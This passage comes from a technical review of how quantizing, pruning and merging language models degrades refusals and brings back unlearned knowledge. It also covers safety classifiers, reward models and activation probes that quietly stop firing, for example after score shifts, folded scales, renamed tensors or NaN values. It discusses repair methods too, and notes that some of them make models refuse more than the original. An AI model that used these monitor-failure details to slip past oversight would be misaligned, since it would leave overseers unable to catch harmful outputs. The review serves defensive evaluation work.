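where c is usually below 1. They report that this formula predicts flip rates for 16 language models. Shrinking alone can't reverse a decision, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive number stays positive. A flip also needs a negative b or some extra noise. For example, with c = 0.8 and b = −0.5, a margin of 2 becomes 1.1 and the decision stays the same, while a margin of 0.5 becomes −0.1 and the decision flips.

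Shrinkage may not be universal. *Sirius-Tiamat* fits the same formula to a model that makes each decision in a single step and finds almost no shrinkage. As precision dropped from 8 to 3 bits, c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, while b fell from −0.02 to −1.23 and the noise grew from 0.14 to 2.47. In both accounts, decisions with small margins flip first.

Ferrara uses margins to explain why the 27-billion-weight model kept refusing. Safety training directly rewards refusing openly harmful requests, so the margin for those refusals may be wide. It puts less pressure on other behaviour, such as avoiding stereotypes in open-ended answers. This explanation is plausible, but Ferrara didn't measure the margins. The explanation must also account for Llama-3.2-1B, which lost most of its refusals of openly harmful requests. That model's margins may have been narrower, or its builds may have disturbed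 them more.

Margins and specific rounding errors together make a good explanation. A decision can flip if its margin is small enough, and the rounding error determines which way each margin moves. If most of the affected margins move towards compliance, the refusal rate falls. With Q4_K_M, they seem to have moved in both directions.

Xu and colleagues traced some of the damage in the KV cache to shared scales. A few activation channels have very large values, which make rounding too coarse for channels with smaller values that share their scale, including some that matter for refusal. The weight of −8.0 had the same effect in the earlier Q4_0 example. Giving each channel its own scale at the most sensitive layer prevented 50% to 100% of the lost refusals there, depending on the model.

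### Judges, languages and conversations

The evidence on refusals comes from open models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion weights. Outsiders can't quantize a model whose weights are private, so these results may not apply to the largest commercial models. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger open model, still lost almost all its refusals with a 2-bit cache, so size doesn't guarantee that refusals survive compression.

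Most of the studies use automated judges. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies, and it agreed with the original judge on about 90% of them without changing the category of any hidden-danger build. This makes it less likely that the results reflect a quirk of one judge, but two language models can make the same mistakes. In Kaya's forced-start test, the judge found harmful content in 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, while human labellers found it in 38%. Xu and colleagues had people check a sample of their judge's labels and found closer agreement.

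Refusal tests also mostly use single English prompts, although users can write in other languages or spread a request over several messages. When Xu and colleagues tested longer conversations with a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals and Mistral-7B lost none. Mistral-7B had lost 15.2% on single prompts, so single-prompt results may not predict what happens over several turns.

### Unlearned knowledge can return

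Some developers try to remove knowledge such as instructions for making weapons or the text of copyrighted books from a trained model. This is called unlearning, and it usually means training the model a little further on what it should forget. Unlike a refusal, unlearning is supposed to work even if a jailbreak gets the model to cooperate.

Quantization can partly undo unlearning. In tests on news articles, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after 4-bit quantization. Zhang and colleagues first reported the effect in 2024, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) says the largest recovery they found was 83%.

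According to *QUAIL* (2026), the effect occurs because unlearning changes the weights so little that rounding can erase the changes, as it erased the small adapter in the earlier example. If the quantizer's steps are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves every weight by 0.004, about 96% of weights will round to the same value as before.

This explanation is probably incomplete. The other 4% of weights change by a full step of 0.1, so the average change is still 0.004. Rounding concentrates what remains of the unlearning in these few large changes and adds ordinary rounding error to all the weights. Unlearning may also be fragile because it depends on precise weight values, so that almost any disturbance brings back some of the knowledge.

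How much forgotten knowledge returns after quantization depends on the unlearning method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, after 4-bit quantization, its method's score for forgotten knowledge rose by 9.4 points on news articles but fell by 5.4 points on books. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery with its own method at 4 or 8 bits. These results come from the papers that introduced the methods, so developers should still check whether the removed knowledge returns in the build they release.

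### Pruning and merging

There is less evidence about pruning, and much of it comes from papers that propose a safer pruning method. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites work by Wei and colleagues (2024), who compromised a model's safety by removing 3% of its weights. They chose those weights for their role in refusals, so removing a different 3% might not have the same effect. In the 2025 paper's tests on three models pruned by 30%, refusal rates on jailbreaks were up to 50% higher with a method that protected safety-related parts than with an ordinary pruning method.

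Pruning can also increase refusals. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) removed half the weights of two chat models, choosing which to remove in order to improve safety. The pruned Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted 91.6% of attacks, slightly more than the unpruned model with an added safety prompt. The pruned Vicuna-7B resisted only 6.3%, which was still more than the original. The choice of weights and the model's existing safety training both seem to matter more than the share of weights removed.

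Merging creates a different problem because two models' safeguards may not combine well. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse harmful prompts and another to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. Four common merging methods all preserved the refusals but largely destroyed the ability to classify.

The paper attributes this to the size of the weight changes. Training for refusal changed each layer's weights four to five times as much as training for classification. Averaging the two models halves both changes, so the refusal change remains much larger. A developer who tested only refusals would have concluded that the merge preserved the model's safeguards.

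People also merge a chat model with its base model, the version from before instruction and safety training, for example to make the chat model's confidence more accurate. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tried this with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. As the base model's share of the merge grew, safety scores on a toxic-text test fell towards the base model's level, while scores on a hazardous-knowledge test stayed about the same.

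The paper argues that such merges add no new risk, because anyone can already download the less safe base model. This is reasonable when the concern is people deliberately looking for a model without safeguards, but it overlooks the risk to a company that deploys the merged model as a chat assistant and expects it to behave like the original.

Merging models can also weaken a refusal without removing it. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that formally refuse a harmful request but then explain at length what people typically do in such situations.

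## Do safety classifiers, reward models and activation monitors survive conversion?

A chat service usually runs other components alongside the model that writes the replies, including safety classifiers (also called guard models) and activation monitors. It may also use reward models, which score how good a reply is. Developers use those scores to train chat models or choose among several drafts. Each of these components outputs a number, and a rule turns that number into a decision.

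### How a small shift moves many decisions

Suppose a classifier gives each message a harm score between 0 and 1, and the service blocks everything above 0.80. The original model blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful test messages, and 60 of those 900 score between 0.80 and 0.82. If conversion lowers every score by 0.02, those 60 messages also get through, so misses rise from 100 to 160. Scores often cluster near the threshold because developers tend to place it where the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap.

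AUROC, a common measure of classifier quality, can't detect this change. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it depends only on the order of the scores, which a uniform shift doesn't affect. Varshney (2026) demonstrated this with artificial data in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. A uniform shift left AUROC exactly the same, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%, not far above guessing.

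Conversion can also weaken the signal relative to the noise, so that harmful and harmless scores overlap more. Unlike a uniform shift in scores, this lowers AUROC, by up to 0.13 in Varshney's data. A developer can tell the two problems apart by plotting each message's converted score against its original score. If the scores have only shifted, the points form a line with a slope of 1 that sits higher or lower than it would without conversion. A weaker signal gives a flatter line or more scatter.

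Compression can sharply lower a model's confidence while leaving almost all its decisions unchanged. *Sirius-Tiamat* compressed Laya, a model with 421 million weights that picks one of several named options in a single step. Deleting its top seven layers changed only about 1% of its choices, but the average probability it gave its chosen option fell from 92% to 35%. A filter that acts only when that probability is above 80% would then ignore most messages. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, with a separate scale for each row or small group of weights, kept the average probability between 87% and 91%.

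### The chance that a decision flips

The margin condition guarantees that a decision survives if no score moves by more than a known amount. When nobody knows such a limit, a developer can treat the changes as random noise and estimate the chance of a flip. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, did this for reward models, which have to prefer one of two replies. The margin m is the difference between the two scores, and conversion changes it to

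m′ = m + e,

where e is normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The preference flips if the noise outweighs the margin. With z = |m|/σ, the chance of this is Φ(−z), the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations below its mean.

A developer can measure σ by running both models on the same pairs and taking the standard deviation of the changes in margin. For one reward model with 8 billion weights, σ was 0.92 after compression to the 4-bit format NF4. At that σ, a pair with a margin of 1.84 (z = 2) has about a 2.3% chance of flipping, and a pair with a margin of 0.46 (z = 0.5) has about a 31% chance.

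The same calculation works for a classifier if z is the distance from a message's score to the threshold, divided by the standard deviation of the score changes. The calculation can then include a uniform shift as well as the noise. The table gives the chance that a harmful message's score falls below the threshold after conversion.

| Original score's distance above the threshold | Noise only | Noise plus a downward shift of σ |
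|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 31% | 69% |
| 1σ | 16% | 50% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 16% |
| 3σ | 0.1% | 2.3% |

Shewale and colleagues tested the model without a shift on 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit quantizer, covering eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The share of flips with z below 2 ranged from 88.9% to 100% across the combinations. The formula gives about 98% if margins are spread evenly near zero, but many other kinds of noise would also put most flips in that range, so this result is weaker support for the model than it may seem.

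The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30 combinations, typically by 20% to 45%. It still did so when the researchers measured σ on half the pairs and counted flips on the other half. They have no explanation for the overestimate, but it is a safer error than an underestimate.

Small models were more fragile, which matters because safety classifiers are often small. Under NF4, the share of comparisons with z below 2 was 24.9% for a model with 0.6 billion weights and 7.0% for one with 8 billion.

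### Where the noise model fails

The formula did worse on generative judges, which are language models that name the better of two replies. Their margin is the difference between the scores of the tokens "A" and "B". The formula underestimated flips in two of six tests. For Qwen2.5-3B with plain rounding to 4 bits, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Many of these flips had z between 3 and 5, where normally distributed noise would cause almost none. Some guard models also answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", so the formula may not hold for them.

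If the test data resemble the service's real traffic, counting flips directly works better than the formula. Shewale and colleagues used 200 comparisons to predict the flip rate on the rest of a benchmark. The measured rate was off by an average of 1.0 percentage points and the formula by 2.35. When they used one dataset to predict the flip rate on another, the measured rate was off by 3.4 points and the formula by 0.6 to 1.1. The flip rate depends on how many near-ties a dataset contains, which the formula can take into account.

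Rounding a model's weights can change far more decisions on one dataset than on another. Rounding Laya's weights to 4 bits in groups of 32 changed 4.3% of its decisions on tasks like those in its training, but 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. *Sirius-Tiamat* counts an item as close to a tie if the top option is less than 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up. By that measure, only 4% of the familiar items were close, compared with 59% of the benchmark questions. Laya's tasks include routing support tickets, not detecting harm, but rounding may likewise change more of a safety classifier's decisions on a new style of attack.

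The noise model also can't predict whether flips will help or hurt. Shewale and colleagues tested reward models on 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones written to be persuasive. The smallest model scored a wrong solution above the correct one on 5.9% of problems before compression and 10.5% after plain 4-bit rounding. NF4 caused 73 harmful flips and 35 helpful ones in that model's family, but 13 harmful and 41 helpful in another family. A developer therefore has to test each combination of model and quantizer on adversarial examples.

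Flips in a reward model can change which replies users see. In one test, a reward model with 1 billion weights and its NF4 version each chose the best of 64 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems. They chose different solutions for 50% of the problems, but the final answer differed for only 4.5%. Replies to harmful requests often have no final answer to compare, and two replies on the same subject can differ greatly in how much dangerous detail they give.

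### What an activation monitor reads after conversion

Most activation monitors are probes, small classifiers that developers train on the activations at one point in a model. Suppose a probe multiplies one activation by 2 and another by −1, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the sum is above 2.0. Activations of 1.5 and 0.8 give a sum of 2.2, which raises the alarm. If quantization changes them to 1.4 and 0.9, the sum is 1.9 and the alarm stays off.

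A rewrite that is exact in real arithmetic can do more damage to a probe than rounding does. Many language models normalise their activations and then multiply each one by a trained scale, and a tool can fold these scales into the next weight matrix. Suppose the normalised activations are 1 and 1 and the scales are 2 and 0.5. Before the rewrite, the probe receives the scaled activations, 2 and 0.5, and gives a score of 3.5. Afterwards it receives 1 and 1, and the score drops to 1.0. The monitor therefore misses a clear alarm, even though the model's output is unchanged because the next matrix now contains the scales.

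A monitor that selects its tensor by name may also read the wrong layer after conversion, because the exporter may rename tensors or renumber layers. This wouldn't cause a shape error in most language models, since every layer's output has the same size. Fusion can also remove the tensor. Developers can prevent this by declaring the tensor as an extra output of the graph, though this may slow the model down.

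### Tests of probes and steering vectors

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three language models with 4 to 8 billion weights, then changed the number format or batch size. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not spam. When the probes were applied at the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of their classifications changed. Changing only the batch size in FP32 changed none of 201,960 classifications.

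Probes that read the model's replies changed 2.8% of their verdicts, nearly all because the two runs had written different text. The probes changed 12.9% of verdicts where the text differed and at most 0.15% where both runs were on the same token. When the text differs, a changed verdict may be correct for the new text. A developer can test the monitor alone by feeding one fixed reply through both models and comparing the readings.

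One of the three models, Gemma-3-4B, failed completely in FP16. Its activations grew too large for the format, and at three of the four layers tested every value became NaN. In standard floating-point arithmetic, the comparison "NaN > 2.0" returns false, so a monitor that only checks whether a score exceeds a threshold would never raise an alarm. The model's token scores were NaN too, so somebody would soon have noticed. A monitor should still treat NaN as an alarm, because an overflow in the probe's own arithmetic could produce NaN in the monitor's score and might not affect the model's replies.

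Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested low-bit weights, which Khatri did not, and found that existing probes remained largely reliable after quantization but often became unreliable after the model was fine-tuned. According to Varshney, the median change in AUROC under quantization was between −0.002 and −0.006 across 840 tests. These results are encouraging, but AUROC doesn't change when all scores shift equally, so it can't show whether a monitor would still raise an alarm at its old threshold.

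Other studies compare the refusal direction before and after quantization, usually by cosine similarity. Researchers estimate this direction from a sample of prompts, so two estimates from the same model also differ a little. Varshney derives the similarity to expect between estimates from two halves of a sample as

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d.

Here n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the number of activations, and ρ is the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations, divided by the typical spread of one activation. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, with n = 89, d = 1,536 and ρ = 61.3, κ is about 218 and the expected similarity is 0.982. Kadadekar's similarities above 0.97 are hard to interpret without such a baseline.

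Varshney found a similarity of 0.9999 after simulated 8-bit rounding and 0.965 after 4-bit rounding. Within the 4-bit model, two halves of the sample gave a similarity of 0.980, clearly above 0.965, so the direction had probably rotated. The rotation is small for monitoring. If the gap between the average harmful and harmless activations stays the same length, a probe along the old direction still measures about 96% of it.

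Steering vectors are fixed lists of numbers that developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse more often. It is unclear whether a vector from the original model still works on a quantized one. Varshney generated 45,000 replies to test this, but withheld the results because the program counted refusals only by matching phrases, and nobody had compared its counts with human judgement.

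### Does a compressed model still recognise danger?

A monitor can work only if the model's internal state still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silent Alarm* on six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using 313 harmful prompts and 320 harmless ones that contained alarming words. Just before each reply began, they estimated which words the model's internal state most favoured and counted those related to risk, illegality or refusal. They then calculated the AUROC of this count, which measures how well it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

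Rounding to 8 bits changed the AUROC by at most 0.011. At 4 bits, it fell from 0.895 to 0.854 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and stayed within 0.01 of the original for four other models. For the sixth, a version of Qwen3-4B with the refusal direction removed, it rose from 0.59 to 0.68. Quantization may have partly undone the removal, much as it can undo unlearning.

When Prosvirnin and colleagues quantized six models to 4 bits, the share of harmful replies fell for four of them and stayed the same for the other two. Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful replies to 18.8% of the prompts, down from 20.4%, even though its internal recognition of danger had weakened. These results don't support the researchers' claim that increased compliance with dangerous prompts is the main vulnerability of quantized models. They base that claim on words that suggest willingness to help, which became relatively more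 common for harmful prompts.

The study also rebuilt its measuring tool for each quantized model, so its results suggest that most of the information about danger remained at 4 bits, but they don't show whether a probe trained on the original model could still detect it. *ApexQuant* (2026), which compresses image models, tests these questions separately by using both a classifier refitted after quantization and the original classifier, unchanged.

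### Repairs and what they cost

The easiest repair is to choose a new threshold for the converted model. In the example at the start of this section, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.78 restores every original decision. In Varshney's artificial data, a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the loss when the signal had weakened.

Choosing a threshold requires labelled messages, and a strict threshold requires many. If a developer wants false alarms on 1% of harmless messages and has 1,000 labelled harmless messages, only about 10 will lie above the threshold. With so few, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%.

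Another option is to divide all the scores by one constant, the temperature, before the software turns them into probabilities. When *Sirius-Tiamat* deleted six of Laya's layers, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9 to 39.2 percentage points. A temperature of about 0.24 corrected most of this. For instance, if two options have scores that differ by 0.5, this temperature raises the top option's probability from 62% to 89%.

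Fitting the temperature on labelled examples reduced the gap to 2.8 points. Matching the original model's probabilities on unlabelled examples worked almost as well, at 3.6 points, so a host without labels can use this method if it can still run the original. Both results come from task types that the fitting data mostly covered. On a task with unfamiliar options, the gap was 14.8 points after fitting on labels and 7.1 after matching the original model, whose own gap was 7.5.

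Retraining a probe takes little computation, since a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has about 4,100 parameters. Most of the work is collecting labelled prompts and running them through each new build, but hosts often don't have the original training prompts. Duan suggests first realigning the converted model's activations with the original's, which needs no labels and sometimes works, then retraining only the probes that still fail.

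Developers can also keep sensitive parts of a model in high precision. In Laya, the final layers, which turn activations into a decision, were the least sensitive, although they seem an obvious choice to protect. Rounding any one of them to 4 bits changed no decisions, while rounding only the matrices that feed the attention mechanism changed 6.8%. In another test, PyTorch's 8-bit mode, which rounds activations as well as weights, changed 30% of Laya's decisions. Keeping the output layer of each feed-forward block in FP32 cut this to 2.9%. This increased the model's size from 452 to 524 megabytes, still well below the 16-bit version's 804. A developer can find such layers by rounding one type of layer at a time and counting the decisions that change.

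The last option is to send close decisions to the original model. Shewale and colleagues had a small 4-bit reward model choose the best of 32 mathematics solutions and rechecked its closest comparisons with the 16-bit version. Rechecking about a quarter of the comparisons recovered 80% of the accuracy lost to compression. Rechecking with a much larger model closed 84% of the accuracy gap between the small and larger models, at an estimated 52% lower cost than scoring everything with the larger model. Rechecking the highest-scoring solutions instead worked slightly better for the same number of rechecks.

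A safety classifier judges messages one at a time instead of picking from a list of candidates, so the natural equivalent is to recheck scores near the threshold with the original model. The host then has to keep the original available, which uses up some or all of the memory that compression saved. Rechecking also misses flipped decisions far from the threshold, like those in the generative judges. To find these, the host can run the original on a random sample of the converted model's decisions that fall far from the threshold.

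## Can a compression tool be made to preserve safety behaviour?

Most of the repairs described so far leave the compression tool unchanged and adjust the thresholds, probes or hosting used with its output. Researchers have also changed the tool itself so that it takes refusals into account when rounding the weights.

A tool preserves refusals if the converted model refuses what the original refuses and answers what the original answers. A tool can also make the model refuse more than the original did. That may be welcome, but it doesn't preserve the original behaviour, and tests of the original don't cover the result.

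### What ordinary quantizers optimise

Many quantizers, including GPTQ, choose the rounding that best reproduces each layer's output on a small sample of text, called the calibration data. For a layer with weights W and calibration inputs X, they try to minimise the reconstruction error

E = ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²,

where Q stands for rounding, and the bars mean squaring every entry of the difference and adding up the squares. If the tool rounds only the weights, Q(X) is just X.

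Refusals affect this error only through the calibration inputs. Suppose a layer has weights of 0.44 and 0.46, and its second input is active only on harmful requests. Ordinary calibration text might supply the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0). The tool can round the second weight to 0.5, 0.4 or even 0 without changing the error. On a harmful request with inputs (0, 5), the output should be 2.3, but the rounded weights give 2.5, 2.0 and 0. Real text rarely leaves an input completely inactive, but the less active an input is, the less the error depends on how its weight is rounded.

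Adding harmful requests to the calibration data helps only partly, because squared error gives an error that changes "Sorry" to "Sure" the same weight as an equally large error that has no effect on the reply.

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared four objectives in the same quantizer, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 4-bit weights and activations. Minimising squared error gave the smallest squared error but also the lowest score, 57.2, on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety. The original model scored 62.6.

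### A loss that pulls and pushes

The best of the four objectives was the researchers' own, the contrastive alignment loss. It compares the converted model with the original chat model and with the base model from before instruction and safety training. The converted model should stay close to the first and away from the second:

L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_conv) on S_top − α × KL(p_base ‖ p_conv) on S_diff.

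- p_chat, p_base and p_conv are the three models' probabilities for the next token.
- KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y)) over the tokens y. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise.
- S_top contains the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most probable. The first KL term pulls the converted model towards the chat model on these tokens.
- S_diff contains the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models. The second KL term, which the loss subtracts, pushes the converted model away from the base model there. These differences include style and instruction-following as well as safety.
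- α sets the strength of the push, and the main experiments use 0.75.

Within each set, the tool first rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The tool uses this loss to adjust a matrix T, not to train the weights. It inserts T and its inverse into each layer, where they cancel out in exact arithmetic because WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X). But they change which numbers the quantizer rounds, and therefore where the rounding errors fall.

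In a made-up example with only two tokens, the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 90% and "Sure" 10%, while the base model gives "Sorry" 20% and "Sure" 80%.

| Converted model's probability of "Sorry" | Pull term | Push term | Loss with α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (closer to the base model) | 0.12 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| 90% (same as the chat model) | 0 | 1.36 | −1.02 |
| 99% (refuses more) | 0.14 | 3.19 | −2.24 |

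The loss is lower at 90% than at 70%, as it should be, but it is lower still at 99%. It falls without limit as the probability of "Sure" approaches zero. Wee and colleagues claim that a version with α = 1 and no token filter is lowest when the converted model exactly matches the chat model. The example contradicts this, because with α = 1 the loss is −1.36 for the exact match and −3.04 for the 99% version. The objective therefore rewards extra refusal as well as preservation, though T limits how far the tool can overshoot.

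In the main tests, the loss raised the SafetyBench score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 60.1, from 57.5 with OSTQuant, the quantizer it builds on. The gains were smaller for Llama-2-7B-Chat (48.9 to 49.7) and Qwen2-7B-Instruct (66.5 to 66.8, a difference of only about 34 questions). The published values of α and the set size were also the ones that scored highest on SafetyBench among those tried, so the 60.1 is probably slightly inflated.

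The method increased the time needed to optimise Llama-2-7B-Chat on one graphics chip only from 22 minutes to 26, and the finished model needs no extra memory. Its average score on 11 general tasks was about one point lower than with OSTQuant.

### Which weights to keep in high precision

A quantizer can also leave some weights unrounded. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* chooses them with a score,

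score = I_safe − β × I_gen.

I_safe is a weight's average squared gradient on harmful requests. It estimates how sensitive the model's behaviour on those requests is to changes in that weight. I_gen is the same quantity for ordinary instructions. The full method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

Suppose a layer has six weights and a budget of 48 bits. Two weights can stay at 16 bits if the other four take 4 bits each. The numbers below are made up, with β set to 1. The last column is I_safe times the square of the rounding error, a rough estimate of the damage from rounding that weight.

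| Weight | I_safe | I_gen | Score | Rounding error (hundredths) | Estimated safety damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | −1 | 3 | 81 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 80 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| E | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The score selects B and C to stay unrounded, which leaves 136 of the 222 units of damage. Keeping A and C unrounded would leave only 61. The score excludes A because A also matters for ordinary instructions, which seems a poor reason to round it, and includes B even though rounding hardly changes B. The damage estimate is itself limited because it treats each weight separately and ignores errors that add up or cancel.

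By default, the method keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, an average of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would therefore take up about 11 gigabytes instead of 16. An ordinary 8-bit version is smaller and, as the next table shows, behaves more like the original. The table gives the percentage of safe replies to 315 harmful prompts in each language.

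| Version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Bits per weight | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| FP8 | 8 | 82.3 | 14.6 | 30.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| AWQ with 60% of weights protected | 11.2 | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |

The protected build gave far more safe replies in Korean and Arabic than the original did. This may be good for users, but it doesn't preserve the original's behaviour. The result also needs an explanation before a developer relies on it, because it is hard to see why a mixture of original and rounded weights should be so much safer than the original weights alone. The gains for Gemma-7B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct were between 3 and 9 points in these two languages.

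The method can use less memory by protecting 20% of the weights, which takes an average of 6.4 bits per weight. At this setting, Llama gave harmful replies to 4.8% of another set of harmful requests, compared with 4.3% at the default setting and 6.1% for the original model. However, its SafetyBench score fell by 2.7 points.

Scattered high-precision weights are awkward to run, because the file has to record where they are and the kernels have to mix two formats within one matrix. Keeping whole layers at higher precision, as with Laya, is simpler, but the developer has to choose which layers to keep within the size limit. Suppose 90 megabytes are available. One layer would use all of it and restore 9 refusals. A second would use 30 megabytes and restore 6, and a third would use 60 and restore 5. The second and third are the better choice if their effects add up, since together they would restore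 11 refusals. The developer should test the combination to check that they do.

### Restoring refusals during quantization

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, start from chat models that have already lost refusals through fine-tuning, and use quantization to bring the refusals back. They first train a linear probe at each layer of the model as it was before fine-tuning, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The quantizer then adjusts its scaling and clipping of the fine-tuned model with two objectives. On harmless calibration prompts it minimises reconstruction error, and on harmful ones it minimises

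ln(1 + e^(−s)),

where s is the probe's score. This loss is 0.69 at a score of 0, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. It always rewards a higher score, whatever the original model's score was, so it doesn't aim to preserve the original's activations.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on general instructions, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data.

| Model | Harmful replies after fine-tuning | With Q-realign (8-bit) | Change in general-knowledge score |
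|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2% | 8.7% | −0.5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | −1.5 points |

Q-realign needed about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory for the 7-billion-weight Llama model and took 40 minutes on a consumer card.

A broken model can also get a low harm score. When all the calibration prompts were harmful, Llama's replies became incoherent, which is why few of them counted as harmful. Rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits cut harmful replies to 2.9%, but it also lowered the general-knowledge score from 47.8 to 28.4, only a little above guessing on four-option questions. Tan and colleagues rightly treat both results as failures.

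### Repairing a model that is already quantized

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, use the original model to teach the quantized one.

1. Both models answer the same prompts. The original's reply counts as preferred and the quantized model's reply as rejected.
2. The tool scores each weight by the size of the weight times its gradient, and selects the top 60% for repair. It repeats this selection during training.
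3. It trains an adapter to make the preferred replies more probable and the rejected ones less probable, relative to the unrepaired model.
4. It rounds the adapter's changes to the low-bit format and adds them to the quantized weights.

The training loss for a preferred reply w and a rejected reply r is

−ln σ(β × [ln(p(w)/p₀(w)) − ln(p(r)/p₀(r))]),

where p and p₀ are the repaired and unrepaired models' probabilities, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. Of the four methods, this comes closest to preservation, because the preferred replies come from the original and can include answers as well as refusals. If the original isn't available, the researchers suggest using replies from another well-aligned model, but the repair would then copy that model's refusals instead.

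Q-resafe worked well on 4-bit versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Quantizing the model with one method and ordinary chat data had raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.3% to about 42%. Q-resafe reduced that share to 1.8% in 1.2 hours of computing time. Repairing only 20% of the weights left it at 13.9%, so the necessary changes weren't confined to a small part of the model. The repaired model also scored 7.1 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 6.65 for the original, which suggests that the repair training did more than undo the rounding.

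In step 4, rounding can erase small corrections, as it erased the small adapter in the earlier example. Rounding in finer steps would preserve them, but the sum would then no longer fit the original 4-bit codes, and the file may need extra space.

A second version of Q-resafe does no training and keeps the selected weights at 16 bits. The researchers tested it with AWQ under decoding settings chosen to weaken refusals. At one setting, the original model answered 25.1% of harmful requests, plain AWQ 42.4% and AWQ with Q-resafe 25.0%. The paper's main comparison of methods sets AWQ's 42.4% against a baseline of 0.3% for the original model, which greatly exaggerates AWQ's effect because the 0.3% comes from an easier test.

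### Calibration data as a safety choice

Some quantizers fine-tune the weights on their calibration data, so a few harmful examples in that data can make a model much less safe. Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. With AQLM, one such quantizer, the 4-bit model answered 77.4% of harmful test requests, compared with 18.5% when the calibration data was ordinary chat. The 8-bit results were similar, at 75.3% and 17.1%, so the increase probably came mostly from training on the harmful examples rather than from rounding.

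Developers can still include harmful requests in calibration data if they pair each one with the original model's refusal, so that the quantizer is optimized to preserve that refusal. Pairing the requests with harmful answers teaches compliance. The calibration set should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, with the original's answers, and cover the languages that users write in.

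Using only the pull term of the contrastive loss with such data would aim directly at preservation, since that term does not reward overshooting. In the comparison of four objectives, matching the chat model in this way over the whole vocabulary scored 58.0 on SafetyBench, below the contrastive loss's 60.1. But the calibration data was 128 samples of Wikipedia text, which contain few refusals to match, so better data might close the gap without the push term.

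A developer who adds test prompts to the calibration set has to reserve others for the final evaluation. Otherwise, a good score may show only that the tool fitted those prompts.

### Do the methods preserve refusals or add them?

Suppose an original model refuses 960 of 1,000 harmful requests and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones that sound alarming. Tool A's build refuses 955 and 22, and tool B's build refuses 990 and 80. B scores better on the harmful requests alone, but it changed at least 90 of the original model's decisions across both sets, whereas A may have changed as few as 7. A paired test on both sets would show which decisions changed and in which direction.

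The evaluations of these four methods concentrate on harmful requests. They check usefulness with general benchmarks such as mathematics, knowledge questions and everyday instructions, which include few harmless requests that sound dangerous. On one of these benchmarks, the protected Llama build's replies beat a reference model's 74% of the time, up from 67% for the original. The build is therefore unlikely to refuse ordinary requests widely, but it might still refuse a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

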